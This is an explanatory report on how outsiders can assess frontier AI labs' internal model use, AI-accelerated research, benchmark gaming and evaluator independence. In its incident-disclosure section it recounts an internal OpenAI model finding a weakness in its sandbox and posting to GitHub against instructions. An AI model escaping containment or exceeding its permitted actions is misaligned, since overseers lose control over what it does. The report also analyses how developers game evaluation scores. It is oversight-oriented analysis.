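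Outsiders can easily miss long delays between internal use and release because they can't measure a delay until the model is released. Suppose a company starts using ten models internally on the same day. It releases six after one month and two after eight months, and never releases the other two. After half a year, an outsider who looks only at released models sees six one-month delays and no sign of the other four models.

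There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a company has little reason to announce that staff used an ordinary model for two weeks before its launch. Anthropic gave the date for Mythos in an account of an unusually cautious release. *Model access for third-parties*, another essay from mid-2026, says earlier lags lasted weeks and guesses that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months in future.

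#### What the release schedule implies

Even without inside information, an outsider can use the pace of releases to estimate how often a company has something newer in use. If it eventually releases every model, then on average

number of newer models in internal use = delay before release / time between releases

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April 2026, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September, an average gap of about two and a half months. If staff get each model 27 days before the public, they have a newer model than the public does a little over a third of the time. If they get it 42 days before, they have one just over half the time. With a delay of four months, they always have at least one newer model, and on average they have 1.6.

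Shelved models would raise these numbers, and so would a growing preference for keeping strong models private. Many researchers expected that preference when Field's group interviewed them in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a different count, 17 of 25, for models with advanced coding or research skills. Interviewees most often cited competitive advantage as the reason for secrecy, and the need for revenue and investment as the reason for release. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

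### What each source of evidence can show

#### System cards and safety announcements

The developer writes the system card and chooses when to publish it. The card can describe internal use in detail, but usually only after the fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the start of internal use to 24 February and reports that the company first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had.

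That is strong evidence of wide internal use, because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing it. But the card appeared six weeks after the use began, and the company's previous Risk Report had discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. This was also the first card Anthropic had published without a general release. If the company had waited for one, the date might have stayed private for months longer.

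Some details remain private even after publication. Anthropic redacted parts of its separate risk report on Mythos Preview. It gave the redacted text to its technical staff and promised it to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers can learn from those comments whether the redactions were reasonable, but not what Anthropic removed.

A safety announcement can reveal a model before its system card does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named Astra as an upcoming model and discussed the risks of developing and testing such models internally. The announcement's date does not show when staff first worked with Astra.

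#### Incident disclosures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most detailed public account of a model in limited internal use. OpenAI built the model to work alone for long periods. During internal use it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account.

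In one internal test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then submitted its method to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

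The disclosure shows the model's state at several points and gives some idea of its tasks. It omits the model's name, the number of staff with access and the date use began. Without a name, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later released the model as a product, so they cannot complete its row in the table of delays.

Developers mostly control when such accounts appear, but they have less control when an incident leaves traces elsewhere, as this one did on GitHub. Those traces can still mislead outsiders about internal use. The GitHub submission came from a test, so anyone who had connected it to an unreleased OpenAI model would have learned that the model existed, but not that staff were using it for their work. Accounts of incidents may also never reveal a model that causes no trouble.

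#### Results credited to unreleased models

About two months before the July disclosure, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. A correct new proof is good evidence of capability, since the model cannot have looked up the answer. It is weaker evidence of internal use, because a few specialists could have run the model once for a demonstration. OpenAI later confirmed that staff were using the model, so an outsider who guessed this would have been right.

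In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. Producing hundreds of papers takes far more running time than producing a single proof, so it is less likely that the model was run only for a one-off demonstration. The papers do not show whether anyone outside the mathematics project used the model. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and how capable the model is depends partly on how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

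#### Staff remarks

Employees know which models they use, but confidentiality agreements, loyalty and a wish to impress affect what they say in public. Some researchers in Field's study expected leaks and a culture of boasting to reveal capabilities.

Employees' remarks are better evidence that they are using a new model than of how good it is. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, several Anthropic employees claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, which quotes the system card, these claims did not hold up when the company looked more closely. An outsider who overheard and believed them would have overestimated what the model had achieved, even though staff did have a new model.

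Outside testers may also know about unreleased models, but their silence is weak evidence that none exist. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone from METR wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had made no public statements about its level of access, except for models it had already reported on. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a closer arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The arrangement's value to the public will depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish.

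#### Legally required reports

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address internal use to some extent. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on internal use | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | High-level safety framework, with a detailed report once a model is on the market |
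| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any point in a model's life |
| Left to the developer | When a model has changed enough to require disclosure | When a model has changed enough to require disclosure | When a change is large enough to require reassessment |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could give a model to a hundred researchers, or let it write code throughout the company, and argue that it did not yet have to do the review.

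Kwon and Casper describe how a model could also change between reports. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to more tools through February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it had no duty to disclose any of them. The next quarterly report is a summary without the underlying test data, and neither law gives regulators a way to check it.

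Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns. The RAISE Act makes large developers register, which SB 53 does not require. Registration gives New York a list of companies but not of the models they use internally.

In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The Act counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and putting it into service can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in real internal use, but nobody has tested that reading. If it fails, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

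The laws reveal less to the public than to regulators. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and both state laws require a public report on a new model only when the developer gives outsiders access. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such requirements may even widen the gap between internal and public models, because they can delay release without slowing internal use.

### Combining the evidence

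Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company's staff already use an unreleased model in their work or the company is still only training and testing it. The numbers here are illustrative. The outsider starts from even odds, roughly what the release schedule implies for a six-week delay.

The company then publishes a striking result from an unnamed model. The outsider thinks it would do so with a probability of 20% if staff were using the model and 5% if they were not, a likelihood ratio of 4. An employee also hints online that exciting things are happening. Employees drop such hints in either case, perhaps 60% of the time if the model is in use and 50% if it is not, so the ratio is only 1.2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,

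odds = 1 × 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 to 1

which is a probability of 4.8/5.8, or 83%.

Suppose the hint was part of the publicity for the result. Once the company decides to publish, employees will post about the result whether or not they use the model, so the hint has a ratio of 1. The odds are then 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

The correction is small because a single hint is weak evidence. Ten independent hints would each multiply the odds by 1.2, for a combined factor of about 6.2, and raise the probability from 80% to 96%. If all ten came from the same publicity effort, the probability should stay at 80%. An outsider who follows a company's employees on social media can easily see ten such posts in a day.

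Publicity may also weaken the result as evidence. If the company needed a success to show investors, there might have been a 15% chance that it would publish even if only the testers had used the model. The ratio would then be 20/15, and the probability would be just 57%.

#### Limited or wide use

A published result may be equally likely whether ten people or ten thousand use a model internally. Suppose the outsider initially assigns a 50% probability to internal use, made up of 35% for limited use and 15% for wide use.

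| State | Before the evidence | Independent result and hint | Both from one publicity effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing only | 50% | 17% | 20% |
| Limited internal use | 35% | 58% | 56% |
| Wide internal use | 15% | 25% | 24% |

Wide use becomes more probable, but limited use is still 2.3 times as probable as wide use, the same ratio as before. Telling the two apart requires evidence that depends on the number of users, such as Anthropic's statement that it had come to use Mythos Preview broadly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some measures of how much the company's researchers use coding agents, but total use could rise because of public models, unreleased ones or both.

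### What computing capacity can bound

Running a model takes chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. An outsider who knows how many a company has, and roughly how many it needs to serve customers, can subtract to estimate the most it could be using for everything else. A company with a million chips that needs at least 400,000 for its customers can use at most 600,000 for training, experiments and internal use together.

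How that remainder is split matters most, and outsiders rarely know it. The researchers interviewed by Field's group described a direct trade-off, since a chip serving customers is unavailable for the company's own research. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to internally deployed ones. A sudden rise would be a sign that a new model had come into use, though companies may regard the figure as commercially sensitive.

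#### Counting the chips

Outsiders can trace most advanced AI chips to an owner but not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report Epoch AI's estimates for the world's 20.2 million such chips:

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

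A separate effort to catalogue large data centres found facilities holding about 15% of the chips, or 3 million. The figure is low partly because the search was limited to the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and less reliable for smaller ones.

Cloud companies own many AI chips and rent them out, so a count of chips by owner may list a developer's capacity under another company's name. The count is most useful for ruling out claims, such as one that a small company secretly runs a model on more chips than it could have obtained.

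*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power readings put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could be hiding, because the operator can vary how much energy each calculation takes.

#### Why capacity does not reveal capability

The same chips can run many copies of a small model or fewer copies of a large one. The 600,000 chips in the example could run 75,000 copies at once if each copy needs 8 chips, or 7,500 if each needs 80. The chip count limits the number of copies multiplied by the size of each, but outsiders can't determine either number from it alone.

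Even knowing how much hardware a company has would not be enough to tell how capable its models are. A company may spend months of computing on a training run that disappoints, or find a method that gets a better model from the same hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would make any fixed chip count a less reliable guide each year. Capability also depends on elicitation. Nobody could have learned from a complete inventory of OpenAI's chips that two settings could nearly triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

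## How much AI research is done by AI, judging by the developers' own figures?

Developers can use a model internally to help build its successor, and outsiders want to know how much this speeds up development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026, but most measure how much staff use AI rather than how much faster the models improve.

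### Anthropic's two headline shares

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but Anthropic couldn't attribute to it, and some that other software generated automatically, so people typed less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. In January, Fortune (2026) reported figures of 100% for one Anthropic engineer and 70% to 90% for the whole company.

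AI can write a high share of the code without replacing human work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed a fifth of that code, they would still have typed 1.6 times as much as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

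The other headline figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each task on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone).

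Claude "leads" a task (level AL4) when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was at AL5.

That jump may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If Claude's share of the effort on many tasks grew from 70% to 80%, and the rater counted anything above 75% as leading, all those tasks would switch category at once.

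Rating errors could also affect the 26% figure. If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten collaborative tasks, the true share would be about 19%. Anthropic has tested a Claude judge for bias in a different study, which compared researchers' next steps with steps that models suggested. Where the researcher had gone off course, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Where the researcher's step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So that judge did not simply favour Claude, but the test did not cover the ratings behind the 26%.

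### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn for that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so outsiders cannot check whether the system meets it.

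OpenAI's own data suggest that the intern needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure counts running time, so an agent that fails for a day adds as much as one that succeeds. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had grown too. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures would imply.

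### Incentives to report high and low figures

Anthropic published its figures while preparing for what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as potentially the biggest public share sale ever. Investors have reason to value a company whose product speeds up its own research, and ambitious recruits may want to work there. Caution can also attract recruits. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

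A finding of rapid acceleration would place a burden on Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

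The threshold concerns the pace of research, so Anthropic can advertise a high share of AI-led work without crossing it. The company was more guarded about pace. Its public risk report in August said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

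We would expect this from a developer avoiding a threshold, but the evidence since then is mixed. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be sued for hiding risks in such filings, so Anthropic had an incentive to say this too. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him, also reports that Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using new models that advance the frontier for research on future ones, except for safety work. These steps slow the company down, so they are better evidence of real concern than words alone. Critics quoted in the same account suspect another motive, that strict rules would protect established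 companies from competition.

### How AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in the same month as the 26% figure, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

Both statements can be true because the slower parts of a job limit its overall speed (Amdahl's law). Suppose AI makes the 26% of work it leads ten times as fast, makes the 64% it collaborates on 1.5 times as fast, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Work that took 100 days would then take 2.6 + 42.7 + 10, or about 55 days, so staff would work 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI-led part a hundred times as fast would raise the overall speedup to only 1.9. Anthropic already has this problem with code review, because people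 cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Faster staff also speed up progress by less than their own gain, because research needs computing power for experiments. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally. Improvements in software then speed up by the square root of the gain in labour. Software is only part of progress too, since larger training runs provide the rest. If L is the speed-up of the staff and w is software's normal share of progress, then

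pace of progress = 1 − w + w × √L

Cotra's figures imply that w is between a half and two-thirds. The table applies the formula to several estimates of L.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up of staff (L) | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, from lines of code | over 2 | over 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

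Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a higher pace takes more labour than the formula implies. She guesses that a lasting doubling of the pace needs a speed-up of about 10 times.

None of these estimates of L is reliable. Kwa (2026), also at METR, derived his from the eightfold increase in code by assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The March poll asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than their median answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the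 same amount.

Such polls have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its framing and small sample. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

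### Evidence that developers control less

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

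The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes three unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the Haiku 5.5 system card, excluded them and was about 1.7.

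The result depends heavily on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

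Anthropic has less control over Epoch AI's public index. The index has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, which doesn't rule out a doubling of the pace in late 2025, because 9.5 points a year followed by 19 would average about the same. But thezvi acknowledges that one could argue from public models alone that the pace has not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. A recent acceleration inside companies would appear in the index only after they released the models.

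METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

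Experiments outside the companies suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two failures are limited evidence, since an agent that succeeded half the time would have a one-in-four chance of failing both times.

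Coding gains also shrink before they reach finished products. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases therefore rose a sixth as much as activity. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 2.2 times as much finished work, and the formula above would give a pace of 1.2 to 1.3. This is only a rough check because research code serves a different purpose from commercial software.

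### A combined estimate

The effect of AI on a developer's pace depends on how much the pace has risen and how much of the rise is due to AI:

effect of AI = 1 + share due to AI × (total acceleration − 1)

| Total acceleration | 50% due to AI | 80% due to AI | 100% due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 (AECI, low end) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (AECI, central estimate) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
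| 2.8 (AECI, high end) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

This report estimates that in October 2026 AI made Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, most likely 1.7 times. The low end uses the trend for all developers and METR's 80%, and is close to the rough check from software releases. The high end is roughly what the October polls would imply if staff had judged their own gains correctly. Using METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the total acceleration would widen the range to 1.2–2.6.

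The measured acceleration affects the answer most. With the share due to AI fixed at 80%, the effect ranges from 1.4 to 2.4 across the AECI confidence interval. It rises only from 1.5 to 1.9 when the acceleration is fixed at 1.9 and AI's share goes from 50% to 100%. Knowing which models and baseline years went into the trend is therefore more informative than another figure for the share of code that Claude wrote.

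The central estimate also shows why people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. By that estimate, the total pace has nearly doubled, but AI accounts for only a factor of 1.7. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain the doubling. Someone who required AI to double the pace by itself would conclude that the company probably had not crossed it.

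The range does not apply to OpenAI. Its September figures cover how much its researchers use agents and how often those agents succeed, but not how fast its models are improving compared with earlier years.

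## Which testing and reporting rules make reports more informative?

The more weight readers give a score, the more a developer gains by raising it without raising capability. This gaming makes the score less informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that readers can learn more if they commit in advance to rely on a report a little less than will seem sensible once they have it.

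### Giving a score less weight

In a simple version of their model,

report = capability + b × g

reader's estimate = b × report

Here b is the weight readers give the report, and g is the developer's taste for gaming, which readers can't see. Across developers, capability and g are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A larger b makes each extra point worth more, so developers game in proportion to it. The expected squared error of the estimate is

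(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from underusing the report's information about capability, and the second is the error from gaming. The second term grows quickly with b because b increases both the amount of gaming and its effect on the estimate.

| What readers do | Weight (b) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commit in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
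| Keep adjusting to what developers do | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Take the report at face value | 1 | 1.00 |

When developers game at level b, the best weight for readers to put on the report is 1/(1 + b²), the share of the report's variation that comes from capability. Readers who start with a weight of 1 find that 0.5 would have been better. Developers game less when the weight is 0.5, so readers raise it to 0.8, and after further adjustments it settles at 0.68.

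Committing to a weight of 0.59 makes readers' error about 9% smaller, but the commitment is hard to keep. Once developers are gaming less, readers could cut the error further, to 0.26, by raising the weight to 0.74. Developers who expect this will game more from the start. Competition makes raising the weight more tempting. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks, and an investor choosing between AI companies is in a similar position. A regulator has no such rivals and can write the weight into a rule, for example by never deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold on the basis of one self-reported score alone.

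Making reports harder to game helps more than readers' self-restraint does. If the same inclination to game moved the report only half as far, readers who made no commitment would settle on giving it a weight of 0.85, with an error of 0.15. It would also help if all developers gamed equally, because readers could then subtract the same amount from every report.

The model assumes that gaming is of no use to readers, but a harness that raises an AI's score may also help customers. Frankel and Kartik find that their result can reverse if readers care enough about the skill behind the gaming.

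### Tests that developers cannot predict

Hiding the tasks makes gaming harder because a developer can only train for tasks it expects. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a developer and an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer decides what to train its model for, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score.

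If the evaluator always uses a fixed, published list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that such a list cannot guarantee the best result for society if it omits tasks that matter. They propose drawing one task at random from a hidden set. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, with more effort on the more likely ones. Their main theorem shows that society's loss is at most a multiple of the gap between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of the tasks, so there is no loss if the two match.

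For example, a developer might know of ten equally important skills when the evaluator has tests for only six. If the evaluator publishes its list of tests, the developer will ignore the other four skills, but if the list is hidden, a developer that thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested will work on all of them. Hiding the list works only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

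A score based on one task is very noisy, however. If a model's results vary by about 20 points from task to task, the average over k tasks has a typical error of 20/√k points. Using more tasks reduces the noise but teaches the developer more about what the evaluator tends to test. In the theorem for repeated tests, the upper limit on society's loss rises in proportion to kt/(kt + M), where t is the number of rounds and M is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, the position after ten rounds is:

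| Tasks per round (k) | Typical error of each score | Limit on society's loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% |
| 16 | 5 points | 29% |
| 64 | 2.5 points | 62% |

The last column gives worst cases, and real losses could be much smaller. The evaluator can also keep adding tasks to fill gaps that users' complaints or incidents reveal. Truong's group simulated this with a pool of tasks built from the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Over 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing without additions but peaked and then fell with them. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which the group considers the default for many benchmarks.

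The simulation involved no real developers, so it tests the theory's logic but not how companies behave. Frequent updates may also be hard to achieve. HELM, a well-known academic benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Some evaluators already keep tasks private. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological skills, shares one set of tasks with nobody and regularly compares models' results on it with their results on the tasks it does share. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to work on. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for flaws. An independent auditor confirmed that many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, which it could do only because it had access to them.

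### Registering tests and keeping the results public

Hidden tasks limit what a developer can prepare for, but the developer can still leave out results. To address this, the developer would register its plans with a third party before testing, listing the tests, the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the result that would count as crossing a capability threshold. Readers could then count the missing results, as Turner's group did with antidepressant trials. They could also interpret an unreported result more easily, since the unraveling argument applies only when readers know that a result exists.

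Readers would also know the number of attempts, so they could correct a best score for luck without guessing.

A developer could get around registration by running the tests first and registering only the ones that went well. Secretly running a drug trial in advance would take months and require patients, but a developer can run many AI benchmarks in a day. Registration is therefore most useful when an outsider runs the test, or when the developer can't see the tasks until it has registered.

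A ban on withdrawing scores would go further, because readers would see every result and not just a list of tests. Singh's group asked Chatbot Arena for such a ban. Developers might respond by picking the best variant in-house and submitting only that one. The ban would still help, because they would choose the variant before Chatbot Arena scored it, so random errors in the scoring would no longer inflate the published score on average. The ban would not stop developers from tuning a model to voters' tastes.

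Requiring developers to publish every test result could backfire for dangerous skills, because a developer can avoid reporting bad results by not testing. The rule therefore also needs to specify which tests the developer must run.

### Reporting standards and how well developers meet them

Readers need to know how a developer obtained its results as well as what they were. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills, has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. They cover the test's relevance, construction and grading, as well as elicitation, results, comparison with people and conclusions. Under one criterion, developers should report what evidence would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends showing it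 to an independent body and including a statement from that body in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least once, in full or in part, but their accounts of individual tests usually met far fewer. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports gave an example question, provided full details of elicitation or named a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions.

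The omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio tested both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report appeared, so OpenAI did not depart from an established standard.

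The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini had.

These figures are a baseline because the reports predate STREAM. They probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting, since Reed's group chose reports with unusually detailed accounts of testing. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

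STREAM's criteria cover only how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could meet all of them and still choose an easy test.

### Who controls outside evaluators?

#### Access and time

Developers decide how long evaluators have with an unreleased model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment, so a failure to find a dangerous skill is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

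#### Money

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that the free computing and access to unreleased models they provide give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

Accenture's position is more awkward. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business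 group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, initially through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. That would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by cutting its budget, but the industry as a whole would still control the money unless someone outside the industry ran the fund.

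#### Publication

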